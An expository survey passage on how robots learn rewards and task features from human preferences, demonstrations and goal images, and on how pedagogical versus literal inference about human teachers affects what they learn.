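In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward performed worse than the one trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward scored it higher. The poor performance therefore came from the learned reward, not from a failure to maximise it.

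In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. From there, moving the spoon toward the mouth reduces both the distance between them and the signed difference between their positions. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative. The network learned to favour a low signed difference instead of a short distance, so a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one in the mouth.

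The same could happen with the fork. If every arrangement the user compares has a gap of 10 cm or more, "a smaller gap is better" predicts all the answers, and a robot that maximises this reward will push the fork against the plate. A few comparisons with gaps below 10 cm would expose the mistake, but test accuracy won't reveal it if the test comparisons, like the training ones, include no gaps that small.

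In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint motion had been slightly more common in high-reward training states, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed, and the arm could spin far faster than in any training example. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was relevant.

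Tien and colleagues also hid a relevant feature, the food, from the reward network in a version of the feeding task where preference learning had worked well. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth, but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward also couldn't observe the food, yet it succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot had enough information to do the task, but not enough to learn the goal.

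For the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network produced a useful reward. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had just completed a scratch, although the existing inputs already contained the information needed to compute this. A feature can therefore be missing in practice even when the network could compute it from its inputs, as with the distance from the correct gap.

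*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates these failures to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Its example is a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end, so agents may learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

In a newer approach, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the person moves an object but leaves the robot's motion unchanged, so only the moved object can explain why the motion has become better or worse. At the dining table, the person could slide the plate away and leave the fork where it is. If this makes a correct arrangement wrong, the fork's place on the table can't be the reason, because it hasn't changed.

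### Teaching one feature at a time

Each demonstration of a task mixes the feature a robot lacks with everything else the person is doing, so *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the person teach that feature separately. When the robot's confidence in a correction falls below a threshold, the method, FERL, has it ask for *feature traces*, short movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's hand over the laptop and moves it away, then does the same in other directions and from other heights.

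A network $\phi_\psi$ learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. For two states $s$ and $s'$, training uses the model

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)} + e^{\phi_\psi(s')}},$$

where $s \succ s'$ means that the feature is stronger in $s$. Every state in a trace should beat every later one, so a little human effort produces a lot of data. The traces in one set of experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length contains $39 \times 38 / 2 = 741$ ordered pairs. Ten of them give 7,410. Another 90 pairs tell the network that all the traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value.

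The robot then adds the feature to its list and sets the feature's weight using the correction it couldn't explain earlier.

An expert taught six features to a real robot arm. With ten traces each, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The most complicated feature, which discouraged the arm from passing between two objects, was the least accurate. In three tasks with one unknown feature, FERL learned a more accurate reward than a neural network trained on full demonstrations, regardless of the number of traces or demonstrations. Bobu, Peng and colleagues report in their survey that features taught this way had about a third of the alignment error of raw states, but that noisy features had about the same error as raw states.

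Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The study therefore didn't test whether someone annoyed by a robot can work out which feature it lacks. Some features, such as comfort, may also be too abstract to show with a movement.

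FERL's input was 27 numbers rather than images. The numbers described the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations together was difficult because the two correlated, so the researchers gave the network only one or the other, which meant they had already partly chosen the relevant features.

To teach the fork's placement, the user could start each trace with the fork 10 cm to the right of the plate and move it from there, sometimes towards the plate and sometimes away from it. The plate would have to be in a different place for some of the traces, because otherwise "near this spot on the table" would explain them all equally well. The expert recorded 40 traces to choose from for a laptop that might be in a new place, and 20 for one that stayed in place.

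### Asking which examples are alike

People can often recognise that two arrangements differ in an important way without being able to name or demonstrate the feature. *SIRL* (2023) uses this ability by asking the robot's user to watch three robot trajectories and pick the two most similar. Training then pulls the embeddings of those two together and pushes the third away. Maeda and colleagues did the same for task progress, but in *SIRL* the user decides which examples belong together.

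The user might see three pictures of the dining table. The first has the plate at the left end and the fork 10 cm from it. The second has the plate at the right end, with the same gap. The third matches the first except that the gap is 3 cm. A user who pairs the first two shows that the gap matters more than the plate's position, even though nobody had listed the gap as a feature. A user thinking about the table's general look might instead pair the first and third, so the answers depend on what the user has in mind.

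The answers show which differences a person notices, but not which arrangement they prefer. This is deliberate, so that one embedding can serve several tasks. The robot then learns the preference for each task separately, and should need less data for it. In the comparisons summarised in Bobu and colleagues' survey, embeddings trained on human judgements were usually better aligned than raw states or an autoencoder's embedding, but scored poorly when the robot had too few answers.

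### Aligning an image encoder

Earlier methods for learning people's features, including FERL and SIRL, worked with hand-defined features or low-dimensional states such as positions. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, apply a similar idea to camera images. Their method, RAPL, has three steps:

1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
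2. Training adjusts a pretrained image encoder so that the second-best video lies closer to the best one than the worst video does.
3. The robot's reward for each new frame is its closeness, in the adjusted embedding, to the matching frames of a video that the person likes.

RAPL compares two videos by matching their frames so that the total distance between the matched frames' embeddings is as small as possible. This minimum is the same Wasserstein distance that bisimulation uses. If each video had only one frame, it would reduce to an ordinary distance between two embeddings, so a planner that works from goal images could use the adjusted encoder directly.

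Standard preference learning uses all the human feedback to train a network that maps images to a reward, while RAPL uses it to train the encoder and computes the reward by comparison with a good example. In one test, a simulated arm had to push objects to a goal region together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, RAPL's reward led to success in about 70% of trials, while standard preference learning and rewards based on other encoders reached no more than about 10%. With 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45%. The policies in these simulations received exact positions, so only the rewards depended on images.

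One of the alternatives based its reward on the distance to a goal image in an embedding that had learned task progress from 500 demonstrations. In a simpler simulated task, the robot had to push an object to a goal region without entering a forbidden zone. This alternative could give a high reward to a robot that entered the zone, as long as the scene came to look more like the goal image, because a picture of the end state can't express a preference about the route.

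Tian and colleagues also used RAPL to adjust policies on a real robot arm. The user wanted the robot to hold a cup by its handle in one task, pick up a fork by the handle and lower it gently into a bowl in another, and hold a bag of chips by the edge in the third. RAPL learned from 20 human rankings per task and then generated 200 more to train the policy. The table shows how often the robot behaved as the user wanted.

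| Source of the preferences | Cup (%) | Fork (%) | Chips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Standard learning, 20 rankings | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Standard learning, 60 rankings | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Each figure comes from only 15 arrangements of the scene, so a gap of 10 or 20 points could easily be chance. But RAPL beat standard learning by at least 30 points on every task when both had 20 rankings. Needing fewer rankings saves considerable effort, since collecting 200 for a single task took about a day.

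RAPL's rankings reflect one person's preference in one task, so its encoder may be less useful for other tasks than an encoder trained on similarity judgements. In the simulated experiments, training changed only the encoder's last layer, so it could give more weight to details that the earlier layers had extracted but couldn't recover details they had discarded. If those layers produce the same output for gaps of 9 cm and 10 cm, the robot can't learn the difference from any number of rankings.

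### Editing the list in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system that lets a person correct the robot's features in ordinary language. Earlier methods each supported only one kind of edit: adding a feature, removing one, or widening the range of situations in which one applies. The new system combines all three, and the paper's experiments show that a robot needs them all to handle the full range of mismatches. The fork's missing gap should be added, the joint speeds that made the reaching arm spin should be removed, and the laptop feature that stayed behind when the laptop moved should apply in a wider range of situations.

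The system relies on a language model's knowledge of common preferences to interpret short corrections, so an unusual preference may need a longer explanation. Someone can name the missing feature in a few seconds by saying "it's the distance from the plate that matters", which is far quicker than recording ten traces, but the robot still has to measure that distance from its camera images.

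## What a teacher's choice of examples reveals

A user who can't name the missing feature may still reveal it through their choice of photographs. Suppose the user photographs the fork beside the plate, then moves both to the other end of the table, swaps the blue cloth for a white one and takes a second picture. People rarely do all that without a reason, and here the user probably wants to show the robot that neither the cloth nor the plate's position matters.

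The size principle treats examples as random draws from the goal set, so it ignores a teacher's reasons for choosing them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with two ways to teach "even numbers": 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Random draws, with repeats allowed, are equally likely to produce either set. A helpful teacher would avoid the first, since a learner would probably take it to mean the number 2. So a learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can also learn from the ones the teacher passed over.

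### The teacher and learner equations

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express this as two equations. The teacher knows the concept $h$ and picks examples $d$ with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha},$$

where $P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)$ is the probability the learner would give to the right concept after seeing $d$. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, and at a very large $\alpha$ always picks the most convincing ones. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so a set of examples that is twice as convincing is twice as likely.

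The learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choice:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point. A common one is the literal learner, who treats the examples as random draws. The first equation then gives a teacher who chooses examples for that learner, and the second gives a *pragmatic learner*, who takes into account that the teacher chose the examples. The two steps can alternate until the probabilities stop changing.

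### Two photographs with the same tablecloth

Suppose the task could depend on the arrangement of fork and plate, the colour of the tablecloth, or both, and the robot starts by giving these three possibilities equal probability. Each feature has two possible values. The user shows the robot two photographs with the same arrangement and the same blue cloth.

If only the arrangement matters, the goal set contains two states, one with each cloth, and two random draws produce this pair with probability $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$. The same is true if only the colour matters. If both matter, only one state is acceptable and the probability is 1. The literal learner therefore gives "both" a probability of $1/(1/4 + 1/4 + 1) = 2/3$ and each of the others 1/6.

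Now suppose that a teacher has taken the first photograph and is deciding what to show in the second. If only the arrangement matters, the teacher can keep the blue cloth or change it. Keeping it leaves the literal learner's probability for "arrangement" at 1/6, while changing it raises that probability to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the teacher keeps the blue cloth with probability

$$\frac{1/6}{1/6 + 1} = \frac{1}{7}.$$

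By the same calculation, a teacher who cares only about colour repeats the arrangement one time in seven. A teacher who cares about both colour and arrangement has to repeat both. The pragmatic learner therefore gives "both" a probability of $1/(1/7 + 1/7 + 1) = 7/9$ and each of the other two options a probability of 1/9.

These figures come from a single round of reasoning. If the teacher expects a pragmatic learner, and the learner knows this, the probability of "both" rises to 10/12, then 13/15, and approaches 1 with further rounds. After enough rounds, a learner who sees two photographs with the same cloth can be almost certain that the cloth matters.

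But the user may have taken two pictures in a row without thinking about the cloth. The photographs would then look the same whatever the user cared about, and the robot should keep its original probabilities.

| How the robot reads the photographs | Arrangement only | Colour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws (literal) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A teacher's choice (pragmatic) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 7/9 |
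| Two shots from one session | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If this user cares only about the arrangement, both learners are too confident that the colour also matters, and the pragmatic learner is the more overconfident of the two.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the user thinks the robot already knows. Suppose the robot is sure that the arrangement matters and gives the colour a 10% chance of mattering too. After two photographs with a blue cloth, a literal learner would give "arrangement only" a probability of 69%. A teacher who knew this would have less reason to change the cloth, and would keep the blue one 41% of the time instead of 14%. Most people probably assume that a robot knows tablecloths seldom matter. If the robot expects them to show this by changing the cloth, it will overestimate the chance that colour matters when they don't.

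### What people choose when they teach

In the main test of these equations, Shafto and colleagues had students play a game about a rectangle on a board. The teacher could see the rectangle and marked two points, which the computer labelled as inside or outside. The learner then had to draw the rectangle from the marked points.

The 18 students who taught chose their points systematically. After an adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the rectangle's corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to its edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

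Identifying a rectangle with certainty takes six points, two inside it at opposite corners and four just outside its edges, but a learner who trusts the teacher's choice of points can make a good guess from two.

A second experiment tested what happens when learners are wrong about where the examples came from. The researchers showed 84 people three lines of different lengths as examples of a "widget" and asked how likely other lines were to be widgets. Some people saw examples that an earlier participant had picked for teaching, and some saw random ones. Independently of this, the researchers told each person either that a teacher had picked the lines or that they were random.

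People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. Those who believed this but had actually seen random lines accepted the narrowest range. They mistook an accidental lack of variety for a deliberate one, as the pragmatic robot did with the two photographs from one session.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho and colleagues extended the model from examples to whole demonstrations. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other's bonus depended on how well a partner who would watch their moves could find it.

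For two of the goals, approaching from one side made it clearer early on where the person was going. People showing the task took that approach on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. Much of this effort was redundant, because reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

People had more to communicate in the second experiment, where the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, making eight possible sets of rules. People in the showing group knew that a partner would have to apply the rules in a different grid. They walked over a greater variety of coloured tiles than the other group, and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times. Stepping back and forth on purple tiles clearly shows that purple is safe, although it would waste time for someone who only wanted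 to reach the goal.

The researchers then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats each demonstration as an expert doing the task. It still learned the rules more accurately from people who were showing the task. A literal learner can therefore benefit from a teacher even if its model does not include one.

A goal image would omit most of these signals. Two routes to the same goal produce the same image, and so do a direct walk and one that loops over every safe tile. Someone who teaches with goal images can communicate only by choosing which finished states to photograph, as in the rectangle game.

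### When teaching is worth the effort

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain why a person would go to this trouble. They describe the person and the robot as players in a game with a shared reward. Only the person knows the reward's parameters, $\theta$, and the robot has to infer them from what the person does. The person teaches only because a robot that knows $\theta$ will earn more reward for both.

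In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is the best choice for any $\theta$ from 41/92 to 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while a person working alone would have a reason to do it only at exactly 0.5.

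Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach. Similarly, fetching a second tablecloth for one photograph can be worth the effort if the robot will lay the table every evening. It makes less sense if the robot is on loan for the weekend.

They also simulated 500 different reward functions in a navigation task. The robot used an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and the simulated person either acted as an expert or chose an instructive route. The expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, so in one example the robot learned where that place was but little else. An instructive route also passed through another good area. Robots that learned from instructive routes did significantly better on every measure.

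Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, bring the robot's side into line with this behaviour. They assume that the person chooses action $a_H$ with probability

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big),$$

where $s$ is the state, $b$ the robot's current belief about $\theta$ and $a_R$ the robot's action. $Q$ is the best result the team can expect from there, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Since $Q$ depends on $b$, an action can be good because it corrects the robot's belief. The robot uses the same formula to interpret what the person does.

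In their simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the person wants salad. When the person waits at one point, a pragmatic robot takes this as evidence for soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added spinach. A literal robot sees the same pause and never works out the recipe.

With four possible recipes, the team made the right one this often:

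| Reliability of the simulated person | Expert and literal robot (%) | Teacher and pragmatic robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($\beta = 1$) | 24 | 29 |
| Medium ($\beta = 2.5$) | 38 | 70 |
| High ($\beta = 5$) | 46 | 97 |
| Perfect | 71 | 100 |

The gains are large, but the simulated teachers behave exactly as the pragmatic robot expects, and real people may not. Fisac and colleagues also point out that the person and the robot need a shared convention. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object, but the team would work just as well if both understood the blue button to mean a red object. Goal images need a convention too, because leaving out the cup is as ambiguous in a photograph as in a sketch.

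Working out the best pair of strategies takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced this computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They found that simulated people still taught, and robots still benefited, in larger problems.

### The cost of misjudging the teacher

A robot usually doesn't know whether its user is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption does more damage when it is wrong. Let $T$ be a person who teaches and $D$ one who simply does the task. Let $P$ be a pragmatic robot and $L$ a literal one. If $U$ is the payoff that a person and a robot share, then

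$$U(T, P) \ge U(T, L) \ge U(D, L) \ge U(D, P).$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help.
2. The teacher chooses actions to suit the literal robot, so someone who ignores the robot can't do better with it.
3. The literal robot is the best response to someone who just does the task, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't help.

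The two mismatched pairs rank second and last, so a literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The argument holds for any task and even for an imperfect teacher, as long as the teacher does no worse with the literal robot than someone who isn't trying to teach.

The pragmatic robot should still be more accurate than the literal robot when people do teach. Milli and Dragan tested this on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues by having each robot guess which of the eight sets of rules was true. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who were just doing the task. But even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal robot. A designer with these results would choose the literal robot for both groups.

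One reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That accuracy would still have been higher than the literal robot's, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways as well.

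Modeling people more realistically did not solve the problem. A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at guessing the rules.

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example that has two possible goals and three kinds of demonstration. Two kinds each identify a goal with certainty, and the third fits both goals. One model of the demonstrator is more accurate than a rival model about how often each kind occurs, so it makes a set of nine demonstrations four times as probable. But only the ambiguous kind requires inference, and there the rival happens to do better. It gives all nine true goals a joint probability of 14.8%, compared with 12.5% for the first model. (The paper misprints an exponent in the rival's figure.) The example relies on a robot that assumes the two goals are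 equally common when one is twice as common as the other, but a real robot's prior could easily be wrong in this way.

Doubt about the teacher can still make a robot more cautious. Suppose the robot in the tablecloth example thinks there is a 70% chance that the user chose the second photograph to teach and a 30% chance that the user took two shots without thinking. If only the arrangement matters, the cloth then stays the same with probability $0.7 \times 1/7 + 0.3 = 0.4$. The probability of "both" becomes $1/(0.4 + 0.4 + 1) = 5/9$, which is lower than for either the literal or the pragmatic learner. The robot would need evidence for the 70%, though, and that probability could differ between features, because a user who carefully moves the plate between shots may never have thought about the lamp.

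Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots on different grounds, arguing that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The first shape needs the next block at the side. The second also needs a block at the side but has room for one on top, and the two can be placed in either order.

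Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot gives it a prior probability $b$. The person places a block at the side. If $k$ actions are equally good for the first shape and $m$ for the second, even a robot that assumes a perfectly rational person can't raise its belief in the first shape above

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

This is the size principle again, applied to sets of good actions instead of goal sets. Here $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, so a prior of 30% rises to only 46%, and the robot builds the second shape. The person's only other option was to put the block on top, which would have been even stronger evidence for the second shape.

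If a person puts the block at the side, a pragmatic robot infers that they want the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top, which would have left no doubt. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this reasoning gives people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

This is a fair reply to the case for literal robots, but more control helps only people who know they have it. If someone wants the second shape but puts a block at the side out of habit, the pragmatic robot would build the first. The evidence for the method comes from proofs and a simulation, so it is unclear how quickly real users would learn to choose their blocks or photographs with this in mind.

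### Artificial tutors and ambiguous goals

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained both the teacher and the learner. The ambiguity in their example would arise in a photograph as well as in a demonstration. A green and a red block are close together on a table, and a blue one is farther away. The teacher wants to show "blue close to green". Moving the blue block to the green one also brings it close to the red one, so the result fits several goals. Moving the green block to the blue one leaves the red block on its own, so the final scene shows which pair matters.

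The experiment used simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 possible goals. A naive tutor learned only to reach the goals. A pedagogical tutor also earned a reward whenever it could infer from its own movements which goal it had been pursuing. In 500 situations where one result could satisfy two goals, the naive tutor's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time and the pedagogical tutor's 9%.

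The learners differed in the same way. A pragmatic learner earned an extra reward when it could infer its goals from its own movements. The table shows how often each learner correctly inferred the tutor's goal.

| Tutor and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal (%) | 500 (%) | 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9 | 68.9 | 75.3 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
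| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2 | 82.2 | 84.7 |

Careful teaching helped most when demonstrations were scarce, which is encouraging for a user with only a few photographs. But the learner still had 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, or 3,500 in total, and it also got feedback from the tutor on whether each guess was right.

The pragmatic learner did much better than the literal one even with a naive tutor. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ranking by Milli and Dragan, because "pragmatic" means something different here. This learner practises behaving in ways that make its own goals easy to tell apart, then uses its own behaviour as a guide to the tutor's. Because it doesn't assume that the tutor is trying to help, it can gain from a tutor who isn't teaching without being misled about the tutor's motives.

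### Choosing goal images

It is safest for a user to choose photographs that even a literal robot could learn from. The user should change every nuisance feature between photographs and, if the robot accepts examples of failure, add *near misses*, scenes that are wrong in only one respect.

On the dining table with five binary features, three pictures are enough:

1. The original photograph is consistent with all 32 choices of relevant features.
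2. In the second, the fork is still 10 cm to the right of the plate, but the user has changed the plate's position, the cloth, the lamp and the cup. Only two choices remain: the fork matters, or nothing does.
3. The third repeats the first scene with the fork 3 cm from the plate, and the user marks it as a failure. Only "the fork matters" is left.

If each nuisance feature had an even chance of changing, a randomly chosen second photograph would do as well as this one only 1 time in 16.

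A teacher should change as many features as possible in examples of success but as few as possible in examples of failure, because a rejection doesn't show which change caused it.

Two photographs of success are not enough for a robot that considers combinations of features. $K$ photographs can vary in at most $K - 1$ directions, so four nuisance features require at least five photographs, with the features changing in different combinations.

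Near misses can also show how precise the robot has to be. A user who would accept any gap from 9 to 11 cm could photograph gaps of 9 and 11 cm as successes and gaps of 8 and 12 cm as failures, much as the students marked the corners of a rectangle and the points just outside it. The failures are important if the robot is a literal learner, because it might accept 8 cm if it saw only the two successes. In the experiment with the lines, people who saw a teacher's examples but believed they were random likewise accepted the widest range of lengths.

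Many methods that learn from goal images accept only successes, though, so a near miss included among those images would teach the robot that a 3 cm gap is fine. Some failures, such as spilling a cup of tea across the table, are also not worth staging.

People may find this advice hard to follow because they forget to change the features they aren't thinking about. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied a similar problem with a card-sorting game. The cards varied in colour, fill, number and shape, and people had to teach a virtual learner a rule about one of these, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. Based on research on cognitive biases, the researchers expected teachers of this rule to keep sorting red and blue cards and to neglect the cards that would show the rule wasn't about shape.

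Their learner therefore tracks both what it has learned and what the teacher probably thinks it has learned. When the two differ, it reports to the teacher what it has learned and which other rule is still possible. They compared it with learners that reported only their own uncertainty, and analysed data from 30 people. Teachers chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that tracked their beliefs, and their ratings suggest they found its feedback more useful.

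A robot with two photographs of a blue tablecloth could likewise tell the user that it understands where the fork goes but is unsure whether the blue cloth is part of the goal. The user could then answer in words or take the next photograph without the cloth.
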